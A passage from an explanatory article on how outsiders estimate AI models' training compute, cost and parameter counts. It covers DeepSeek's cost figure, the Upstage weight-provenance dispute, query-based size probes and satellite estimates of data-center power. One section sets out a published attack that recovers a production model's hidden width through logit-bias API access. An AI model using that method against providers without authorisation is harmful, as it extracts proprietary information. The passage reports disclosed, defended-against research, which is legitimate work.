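The same arithmetic sometimes gives an odd result. The South Korean developer Upstage says its Solar Open 2 250B, which has 15 billion active parameters, trained on about 12 trillion tokens and took 2 million chip-hours on Nvidia B200s. That works out at 150 trillion operations per second per chip, about 7% of the B200's 16-bit rating of roughly 2,250 trillion. The hours may include experiments and post-training, the training may have been inefficient, or one of the figures may be wrong. An outsider can't tell which, but could reasonably ask Upstage.

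### The $5.6 million model

DeepSeek's report on V3 also gave a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so it isn't a record of money spent. The company trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 chips. The figure covers pre-training, context extension and post-training. DeepSeek stated in the report that it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips.

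The figure of about $6 million got far more attention a month later, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many news stories presented it as the cost of R1, or as what DeepSeek had needed to catch up with American companies that were spending billions. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. Training R1 cost $294,000 on top of the cost of V3, according to a paper DeepSeek published in *Nature* that September.

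Critics mostly objected to the comparison. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, since training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. He considered V3 roughly in line with the usual fall in costs. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. Some critics also suspected that DeepSeek had far more chips than it disclosed.

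Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, was among the defenders. He pointed out that DeepSeek had been clear about what it left out, and argued that 2,048 H800s could process the stated number of tokens in the stated hours. His argument is essentially the check above and has the same weakness.

The defenders were probably right about the figure and the critics about how people used it. The hardware estimate doesn't contradict the $5.576 million, because a company uses its chips for many models and keeps them afterwards. A fairer cost for V3 alone would also include the experiments and failed attempts. If these multiplied the compute by 1.2 to 4, as Cottier and colleagues found for other models, the total at $2 per chip-hour would be about $7 million to $22 million. That is still cheap, but the estimate depends on DeepSeek's count of chip-hours, which outsiders have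 to take largely on trust.

### Did Upstage train Solar Open 100B from scratch?

Weights can also provide evidence about where a model came from. The origins of models became a national controversy in South Korea in January 2026, during a government competition in which five teams were developing domestic AI models. Each team's model had to be its own work. According to KoreaTechDesk, the science ministry's criteria for training "from scratch" included starting from random parameters and being able to trace the whole training process.

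On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, claimed on LinkedIn that Upstage had derived its entry, Solar Open 100B, from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko cited a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the signals passing through each layer.

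The measure was cosine similarity. It treats each list of parameters as an arrow and compares the directions:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. LayerNorm parameters are nearly all positive and tend to cluster around a common value, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though one rises where the other falls. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average first, so it compares only the ups and downs and gives −1 for these two lists.

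Upstage replied the next day with a public session in Seoul, where its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, argued that LayerNorm similarity would be high between almost any two language models. Kim also distinguished borrowing ideas for an architecture or a style of code, which is compatible with training from scratch, from reusing trained weights, which is not. Borrowing code is common. Türkoğlu found that 39 of the 48 model designs added to Hugging Face's library in 2025 take at least two of their three core blocks from another model's code, though this is partly because of how the library's programmers write it.

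Kim then showed training logs, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and a chart of the model's error, which started high and gradually fell. A model fine-tuned from GLM would normally start with a much lower error.

On 3 January Ko apologized for going public "without more rigorously verifying the basis", in DigitalToday's translation. Sionic AI's published correction, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, is much better evidence than the original claim because it includes comparison models. It gives the original similarity as 0.99, while the press reported 96.8%. Averaged over matching layers, Solar and GLM had a cosine similarity of 0.95 but a correlation of only 0.01. Layers that didn't match were almost as similar, at 0.94, which is hard to explain if one model was a copy of the other.

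Sionic used INTELLECT-3, which another developer had fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, as a known derivative. Its correlation with GLM was about 1.0, even though fine-tuning had changed some of the LayerNorm values. Sionic used Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE as an unrelated model. Its cosine similarity with both Solar and GLM reached 0.99 at the most similar layers, but the correlation was 0.02 or less. By correlation, Solar also looked unrelated to GLM.

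The correction removes the evidence for copying, but it doesn't prove that Upstage started from random parameters. Sionic compared about 190,000 of roughly 100 billion parameters and concluded that LayerNorm alone can't show whether Upstage did. A developer who wanted to hide a copy could also reorder a model's internal channels consistently, which would remove the correlation without changing how the model works. So although a correlation near 1 is strong evidence of copying, one near 0 is weaker evidence of independence. Sionic recommended two more robust methods, HuRef and REEF. HuRef uses the directions of parameter vectors, which change little in fine-tuning, and REEF compares the models' internal responses.

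KoreaTechDesk reported that Upstage found that only 0.0004% of Solar's parameters matched GLM's. This looks like a misunderstanding. The figure is probably the share of parameters in dispute, not the share that matched, because two sets of LayerNorm parameters per layer make up about 0.0004% of the model.

The best evidence that Upstage trained the model from scratch came from its own logs and checkpoints. Outsiders with only the released files could not have produced this evidence, and they had to trust that the logs belonged to the released model. Checkpoints are harder to fake than logs because each has to be a working, partly trained version of the final model.

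The ministry announced on 15 January that Upstage, LG AI Research and SK Telecom had passed the first round and that Naver Cloud and NC AI had been eliminated (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). Naver Cloud failed the independence requirement because of the weights of its encoder, a component that converts input such as images into a form the model can use (Inven Global, *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project*, 2026). Upstage also passed the second round in August (Asia Business Daily, *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation*, 2026).

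## Estimating the size of a closed model by querying it

Outsiders can't count a closed model's parameters, so researchers have tried to infer its size from its replies to queries, its response times, and its price. The most precise method recovered only one dimension of the model, and providers have since mostly blocked it. The remaining methods give either loose lower bounds or estimates that could easily be several times too high or too low.

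### Reading a model's width from its output scores

Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. It computes them from a much shorter list of numbers that represents the text so far. The length of that list is the model's width, or hidden dimension. For a model with width *d* and a vocabulary of *v* tokens, the last step is

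$$z = Wh$$

where *h* is the internal list of *d* numbers, *W* is a fixed table with *v* rows and *d* columns, and *z* is the list of *v* logits.

Because *v* is much larger than *d*, the logits can't all vary freely. For example, a toy model might have a width of 2, a vocabulary of four tokens, and a matrix *W* with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). If *h* is (2, 1), the logits are 2, 1, 3 and 1. If *h* is (1, 3), they are 1, 3, 4 and −2. Whatever the prompt, the third logit is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is the first minus the second. Someone who saw only the logits could notice that only two of the four vary independently and conclude that the width is 2.

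In general, the logits from *n* prompts form the columns of a matrix *Q* = *WH*, where the columns of *H* are the internal lists for those prompts. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a combination of the others. The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor, and *H* has only *d* rows, so the rank of *Q* is at most *d*. As an outsider adds prompts, the rank rises until it reaches *d* and then stops.

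Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact on commercial models. Computers round numbers, so measured columns are never exactly dependent. The researchers therefore measured how much each additional direction contributed to the outputs and looked for the point where the contributions suddenly became tiny. They tested the method on six open models, and for five of them the estimate was within one of the true width. The estimate for GPT-2 Small was 757 instead of 768, because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

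Commercial APIs returned the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but some also let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, which was enough to recover the remaining logits. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 50%, and this rises to 52% when a customer lowers another token's logit by 1. Lowering a logit by 1 removes about 63% of that token's weight. The total weight of all tokens therefore fell by 1 − 0.50/0.52, or 3.8%, so the other token's original probability was 3.8% divided by 0.63, or about 6%. A customer who repeats this for enough tokens and prompts can fill in the matrix.

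Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI approved the work in advance and helped confirm that the method worked. Researchers who estimate the size of closed models almost never get such confirmation.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published a very similar method the same month and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096, for under $1,000. They argued that providers should keep this kind of access because customers could use it to detect unannounced changes to a model. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis,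 Wang and colleagues, 2026), most providers now show only the probability of the token the model produced and no longer let customers adjust the logits.

Even an exact width is a poor guide to a model's total size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 have the same width, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. GPT-3 was wider than either and had only 175 billion.

### NightVision

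Ellis and colleagues examined whether the newer restrictions hide a model's design. Their method, NightVision, uses the probability of each token the model produces and the model's response time.

To find the width, they still need a matrix with no missing entries, but they can't choose which token's probability to see. They send the model odd prompts, made of characters such as emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, after which no next token is especially likely. They sample each prompt up to a million times and record the probability of every token that comes up. Then they discard prompts and tokens until every remaining token has appeared at least once for every remaining prompt. The method takes so many samples because the number of remaining tokens has to exceed the width.

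The number of layers comes from timing. For a long prompt, most of the delay before the first token of the reply comes from processing the input. NightVision models this delay as

$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *ℓ* is the prompt's length in tokens and *d* is the width. The constants *α* and *β* come from timing open models whose dimensions are known. With *d* already estimated, the equation gives *L*.

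The last step assumes that the model is built like Meta's Llama models. With the default proportions, the parameter count is approximately

$$P \approx 13Ld^2 + 2vd.$$

A model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 would have about 8 billion parameters. Timing fixes the product of the number of layers and the width, so an error in the width partly cancels out. If the width estimate is 23% too high, the layer estimate will be about 19% too low, and the parameter count will be roughly 23% too high, instead of the 51% it would be if the layer estimate were correct.

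Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. Its width estimates were off by 23% on average. Four were exactly right, and 12 were within 10%. For models above 3 billion parameters, the estimated parameter count was off by about 53% on average when the true width was known, and by about 65% when the width was also estimated. For smaller models, the error was often over 100%.

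NightVision is also expensive. It needs more than 2 × 10¹¹ tokens for a model with billions of parameters, and the median in the tests was about 4 × 10¹¹. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the median comes to

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{11}}{10^{6}} \times \$1 = \$400{,}000.$$

At $5 per million tokens, the median budget would cost $2 million. The largest budget, 20,000 prompts sampled a million times each, averages about 40 tokens per request. At that average, the median budget would take around 10 billion requests, or nearly four months at 1,000 requests a second, and the provider would presumably notice that much traffic.

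The bigger problem is that the size formula fails for mixture-of-experts models, the kind outsiders most want to measure. Even with the correct depth and width for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (61 layers and 7,168), the formula with its default proportions gives about 43 billion parameters. That is about 37 times too low, because the formula assumes one ordinary block per layer instead of hundreds of experts. Ellis and colleagues included some smaller mixture-of-experts models and recovered their widths unusually well, to within 9% on average. But they acknowledge that they haven't tested the timing method on mixture-of-experts models as companies deploy them.

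### Estimating size from obscure facts

A different approach is to ask the model questions about obscure facts. A small model can learn to reason well, but it can't work out the year in which a little-known Indonesian college opened unless it has stored the answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used this idea to estimate the sizes of dozens of closed models. Its estimate of nearly 10 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spread quickly online after the paper first appeared in April 2026.

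The theory starts from experiments suggesting that a model stores roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, so storing it would use perhaps two to five parameters. Answering 1,400 such questions would therefore imply a minimum size of only a few thousand parameters. The estimates in the trillions come instead from a statistical pattern that Li measured, in which larger models tend to know more obscure facts.

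The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. One question in the easiest tier is about the capital of Norway, and one in the hardest is about which body of water a minor Russian river flows into. Each question's tier depended on which of six reference models answered it correctly. The models increased in size from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question went into the fourth tier if the fourth model answered it correctly and the third didn't. In the April version, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, and a model's overall score was the average of its seven tier scores.

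Li then fitted a line to 89 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

$$A = 0.147 \log_{10} N + 0.132$$

Here *A* is the score and *N* is the total number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 15 points. To estimate the size of a closed model, an outsider measures *A* and solves for *N*. GPT-5.5 scored 0.719, so

$$\log_{10} N = \frac{0.719 - 0.132}{0.147} \approx 3.99$$

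and *N* is about 9,800 billion, or 9.8 trillion. (The paper has 9.7 trillion, from unrounded numbers.) Size depends exponentially on the score, so one extra point of accuracy raises the estimate by 17%. The paper gave a 90% interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

### From 9.7 trillion to 1.5 trillion

Two outside researchers reran the released code and found that it set every negative tier score to zero, although the paper said tier scores could be negative. This mostly raised the scores of small models, which guess more and so get more wrong answers. Their higher scores made the fitted line flatter, and on a flatter line a high score corresponds to a much larger model.

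They also flagged 131 of the questions, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong. Many of these asked about a researcher who shares a name with other researchers. After they removed these questions and the floor of zero, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Removing the floor made the line fit the open models worse, so it was not clearly the better statistical choice. They did not claim that 1.5 trillion was right, but took the fall as evidence that the method was too sensitive to such choices.

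The paper's author largely agreed. In a public reply, he listed the results of 12 combinations of scoring rules and calibration models, in which the estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models and that he should have reported a range.

The revised paper, from July 2026, drops the penalty for wrong answers, corrects or replaces some of the questions and uses 93 open models. The line fitted to their scores has a slope of 0.159 and an intercept of 0.242. R² is the share of the variation in those scores that model size accounts for, so a value near 1 means a close fit. GPT-5.5 answers 82.6% of the questions correctly, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li also shows how the estimate would change under other scoring rules.

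| Penalty for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores raised to zero | R² on open models | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Makes no difference | 0.910 | 4.7 trillion |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.935 | 4.6 trillion |
| 0.5 | No | 0.905 | 2.2 trillion |
| 1 | Yes | 0.934 | 4.9 trillion |
| 1 | No | 0.830 | 1.5 trillion |
| 2 | No | 0.723 | 0.97 trillion |

Two of these rules fit the open models almost equally well, with R² of 0.910 and 0.905, yet one gives an estimate more than twice as large as the other. The choice of rule also changes comparisons between companies. GPT-4.1 is estimated to be about four times as large as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with no penalty, but both are estimated at 1.2 trillion parameters with a penalty of 1 and the floor, because GPT-4.1 tends to guess and Opus 4.7 tends to refuse. Li prefers no penalty because it leaves nothing to tune, which is sensible but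 doesn't make the estimate more likely to be correct.

Refusals are a serious problem for the method however it scores wrong answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.6% and its successor, Sonnet 4, scores 51.1%. By the revised line, these scores correspond to about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters, which would mean Anthropic shrank the model more than twentyfold. It's far more likely that Sonnet 4 scores lower because it declines to answer more often, since it refused 85% of fifth-tier questions, against 15% for its predecessor. Li therefore treats estimates for models that refuse a lot as lower bounds.

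Several findings about open models did hold up. Knowledge of obscure facts rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of model size. At a given size, it did not noticeably improve between 2023 and April 2026, and the outside researchers could not overturn this result. This helps the method because a calibration based partly on older models doesn't go out of date quickly. By contrast, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about two points a month at a given size, so they would be a poor guide to a model's size.

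In the revision, total parameters also predict factual knowledge better than active parameters do among mixture-of-experts models, with an R² of 0.67 versus 0.41. This gap somewhat overstates the advantage, because the active counts in the sample cover a narrow range. Still, the result suggests that factual questions can detect expert parameters that a speed-based method would mostly miss.

### Famous texts and lower bounds

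*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests models on texts that nearly every developer will have included in its training data, rather than on obscure facts. The model receives fragments of 37 works, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and predicts the next word. Larger models memorize more of these texts, so they tend to get more words right.

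Each fragment is between 4 and 24 tokens long. The test samples 100 places in each text for each length and tries five wordings of the instruction. Including four obscure works for comparison, the test uses 123,000 prompts and a few million tokens of input, about a hundred-thousandth of what NightVision needs. The test also works when the API doesn't show probabilities.

Nikolić estimates size from the results in two ways. The first combines all the accuracies into a single number and fits a curve to 19 open dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. When the study left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. The second compares the target with each dense model. If the target predicts the texts significantly better than a model with 111 billion parameters, it probably has at least 111 billion.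 The reported lower bound is the larger of half the curve's estimate and the size of the largest dense model that the target beats.

The result is a lower bound because a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time, may remember less than a dense model with the same total. Nikolić assumes that it won't remember more. If that is right, a target that does as well as a dense model of a certain size has at least that many parameters in total, but it could have far more.

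All 16 open mixture-of-experts models in the study had more parameters than their estimated lower bounds, which ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. However, the assumption behind the bounds is not certain to hold. The curve put WizardLM-2 8x22B at 302 billion parameters when it has 176 billion, and the bound was valid only because the method halves the curve's estimate. The lower bounds have held in every test so far, but no one has proved that they always will.

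For closed models, the lower bounds include 111 billion parameters for GPT-4o, 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4 and 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6. The study did not test GPT-5.5. The largest dense models available for comparison have 405 billion parameters, so a direct comparison can't give a higher bound than that, even if the target model is much larger.

Sonnet 4's recall of famous texts provides a useful check on the factual questions. By Li's revised line, its score on those questions corresponds to 49 billion parameters, or about 160 billion after multiplying by the usual error factor of 3.2. Its recall of famous texts suggests at least 405 billion. The most natural explanation is that Sonnet 4 won't guess at obscure facts, such as the subfield of a little-known computer scientist, although it will complete a line of *Hamlet*.

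The bounds also don't support Nikolić's inference that OpenAI has stopped making its models larger, which is based on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all having a bound of 111 billion. Four of the open mixture-of-experts models have the same bound, and their true sizes range from 397 billion to 1 trillion, so OpenAI's three models could differ by just as much.

A developer could also make a model appear smaller on this test than it is by training it not to recite famous books, perhaps to avoid copyright trouble.

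### Price and speed

Before these tests existed, outsiders mostly guessed a closed model's size from its price and speed. To generate each token, the hardware has to read the model's active parameters from memory, so a larger model is usually slower and more expensive to run.

*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, Epoch AI, December 2024) contains the best-known estimate of this kind. At the time, GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens per second and cost $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo generated at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Epoch AI modeled how fast and how cheaply a company could run GPT-4, or smaller versions of it, on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. According to this model, GPT-4 would have to shrink to about an eighth of its size to match GPT-4o's speed and price.

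Erdil assumed that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters and from that estimated that GPT-4o has around 200 billion, which he warned could easily be off by a factor of two. His article gives no source for the 1.8 trillion figure, and OpenAI left GPT-4's size out of its technical report. Any error in that figure would carry over to the GPT-4o estimate in the same proportion.

The estimate also depends on OpenAI's profit margin. A million tokens sold for $10 cost OpenAI $5 to produce if half the price was profit, but only $2 if four-fifths was, which would suggest a much smaller model. The assumed margin mattered even more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost $15 per million tokens and generated about 60 tokens per second. Erdil noted that a very efficient company might be able to run even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. He settled on 400 billion parameters largely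 because he expected Anthropic to charge a large markup.

Newer chips, lower-precision numbers and serving more customers at once can also make a model cheaper to run without reducing its number of parameters. Two mixture-of-experts models with similar speeds may have very different total sizes. The 2024 prices are out of date, but any estimate from today's prices has the same problems.

### Four estimates for GPT-4o

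GPT-4o is a good model for comparing these methods because all of them except the width-based ones have produced a size estimate for it. Li's revised paper reports that GPT-4o answers 65.4% of the questions correctly, which corresponds to about 390 billion parameters on the revised line.

| Basis | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, April 2026 (Li) | 720 billion | 241 billion to 2.1 trillion |
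| Factual questions, July 2026 (Li) | about 390 billion | about 120 billion to 1.2 trillion |
| Famous texts (Nikolić) | at least 111 billion | no upper limit |
| Price and speed (Erdil) | about 200 billion | about 100 to 400 billion |

A size between 120 and 400 billion parameters is consistent with the last three rows. This agreement is mildly reassuring, because price has little to do with how well a model remembers *Alice in Wonderland*. But the ranges are so wide that they would probably overlap even if one of the methods were quite inaccurate. By the grades used here, GPT-4o's size is bounded, but only if the assumptions behind the ranges hold. GPT-5.5's size is bounded even more loosely.

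A method can have an R² above 0.9 and still give poor estimates, partly because the open models vary so much in size. The largest in Li's sample is about 12,000 times the size of the smallest, so a line can account for most of the variation even if it only separates tiny models from huge ones. When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 14% of the estimates were off by more than a factor of three. The estimate for one version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about a tenth of its actual size.

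Estimates for the largest closed models also require extrapolating the line beyond the data. Very few of the open models in the sample have a trillion parameters or more, and none has more than 1.6 trillion, so an estimate of 4.7 trillion assumes that the trend continues. Adding Kimi K3, which has a stated 2.8 trillion parameters, would reduce the extrapolation.

The most basic problem is that closed models may differ from open ones in ways these tests can't detect. Their developers may use different training data, train them to refuse more often, or train a small model on a large one's outputs. Leaving out one open model at a time doesn't test for this, because the other 92 usually include models from the same developer. Leaving out all of a developer's models at once would be a harder and more informative test, but it would still only compare open models with each other. Carlini and colleagues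 could confirm their method with OpenAI, but no one with the true figures has publicly checked the estimates for GPT-4o or GPT-5.5.

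## Estimating training compute from chips, power and company accounts

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, running for weeks or months in buildings that satellites can photograph, and the cost shows up in company accounts. Outsiders can use this evidence to estimate a closed model's training compute without querying the model. The evidence gives a reasonable upper limit on how much compute a company could have used, but estimating the figure for one model requires assumptions that outsiders mostly can't check.

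### Epoch AI's methods

When a developer doesn't state a model's training compute, Epoch AI prefers to calculate it from the model's architecture and training data, usually with the 6*ND* rule. But developers of closed frontier models hardly ever publish those details.

The next option is to start from the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization}$$

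Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that the training run achieves. OpenAI, for example, stated that it trained an early image model, iGPT-L, for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. It didn't give the utilization, so Epoch AI assumed 30%:

$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times (1.25 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.3 \approx 8.1 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP.}$$

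At 50%, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²², so this assumption alone can't change the result much. Other gaps matter more: the paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports a week of training on one V100 but not the number format, which could change the result fourfold.

Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three error bands (a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way), depending on gaps like these. If only the utilization is unknown, the estimate can still get the narrowest band, labeled "confident". The MedBERT estimate is in the middle band, "likely". If Epoch AI also has to guess the number of chips or the length of the run, the estimate usually gets the widest band, "speculative".

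When almost nothing is known about how a closed model was trained, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute at the closed model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method by leaving models with known compute out of the fit and estimating theirs. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

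That is respectable, but the method is of little use for current models. An S-shaped curve is nearly flat at the top, so for a model that scores close to 100%, a tiny difference in score means a huge difference in estimated compute. Training methods also improve, so newer models can reach a given score with less compute than the curve implies. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation before answering, as most frontier models now do.

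### Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is the one for xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. It was still the largest known run more than a year later, probably more because developers disclose little about newer models than because those models' runs were smaller.

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, based on what it knew about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled it up. It warns that xAI's statements are often vague. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports one of them, that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute as Grok 3 for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. Converting that ratio into an amount of compute requires knowing how much Grok 3 used for the same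 stage.

The two numbers for Grok 4 imply that each chip averaged about 565 trillion operations per second. That is 29% of an H100's 8-bit rating, or 57% of its 16-bit rating, which is above Epoch AI's usual range of 30% to 50%. So the estimate seems to require either 8-bit training or a very efficient run.

Estimates for closed models can also change a lot. Epoch AI's 2025 list of large models put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Power & grid demand*, a web page on the electricity use of American data centers, has a later copy of Epoch AI's data that lists GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁶, six times as much. The same table lists GPT-5 at about 6 × 10²⁵, which is close to the old figure for GPT-4.5 but only a sixth of the new one. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 once experiments are included.

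Some entries rest on even less evidence. The 2025 list estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, largely on the assumption that it needed more compute than Anthropic's Sonnet models because it is bigger. Epoch AI labels this estimate speculative and gives it a 90% interval of about 5 × 10²⁴ to nearly 5 × 10²⁷.

### Measuring a data center from above

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and something has to remove it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database uses this to estimate IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment itself. Analysts count the cooling units in satellite images, measure their fans, and estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Then

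$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

where the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting.

At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow in the building's permit converts to about 212 megawatts. Most results are rougher. Epoch AI estimates that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can produce a much larger error. The analysts first calculated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

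Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so local governments usually require a data center's owner to state their number and size in permits, which helps outsiders estimate the site's power. But permits describe plans, and the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup power than they use at their peak. Outsiders can also check the power supply. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 12 gas turbines at Colossus 1, a data center xAI built in Memphis, and put the total supply, including the grid connection, at about 500 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives a figure of 340 megawatts for IT power. Adding Epoch AI's default 40% for cooling and other overheads brings that to 476 megawatts, close to Cleanview's total.

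Satellite images can also show that a company has exaggerated. Early in 2026 Elon Musk announced that xAI's newer Memphis site, Colossus 2, had reached one gigawatt. An image published by Epoch AI showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists just 239 megawatts of IT power in operation on 13 January and puts the site at 946 megawatts by mid-June.

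Outsiders need indirect evidence to tell whether a finished building is running. For Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses the colored streaks that moving fan blades leave in satellite images, water vapor above the cooling towers, and cars parked outside. It estimates the site's IT power at 170 megawatts, revised down from 184 in November 2026.

Power is a poor measure of compute unless an outsider also knows which chips a data center uses. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, only 7% of its computing capacity. Horinger's Huawei chips do less computation per watt than Colossus 2's Nvidia chips. Which data center is largest also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle first, with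 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 has more computing capacity, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, compared with roughly 700,000 at New Carlisle.

### An upper bound for Colossus 2

Someone who knows a site's power and its chips can calculate the most training it could do. xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing describes the chips at Colossus 2. As Epoch AI reads it, the site has 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and at least 330,000 GB300s, which with their servers need about 830 megawatts. That is 1.89 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which makes 2.15 kilowatts, so

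$$\frac{946 \text{ megawatts}}{2.15 \text{ kilowatts}} \approx 440{,}000 \text{ chips.}$$

Epoch AI's estimate of the site's speed, 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, works out at 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. A 90-day run lasts 7.78 million seconds. At 50% utilization, the top of the usual range, the total is

$$(2.2 \times 10^{21}) \times (7.78 \times 10^{6}) \times 0.5 \approx 8.6 \times 10^{27} \text{ FLOP,}$$

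or about 17 times the estimate for Grok 4.

The first step is not fully independent of the company. Epoch AI's 946 megawatts is almost exactly SpaceX's 830 plus 14%, so dividing it by the power per chip just recovers SpaceX's own chip count. The satellite images provide an independent check, because they show enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power, which would support 395,000 chips and 7.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The filing and the images agree to within about 10%.

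Utilization matters more than that difference. DeepSeek-V3's chips averaged only 17% of their 8-bit rating, and at that utilization Colossus 2 would perform 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. The 8.6 × 10²⁷ figure is an upper bound only for a run of the stated length, precision and efficiency. A longer run would raise the bound in proportion, and training with 4-bit numbers could at least double the speed of the chips.

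The same calculation for Horinger gives 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still more than the estimate for Grok 4. The figure would be about half that if Huawei's chips had to train with 16-bit numbers. So a site with 7% of Colossus 2's capacity could perhaps have hosted the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. Outsiders can use bounds like these to reject extravagant claims, but not to determine which of the many possible runs took place.

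### What the chips were doing

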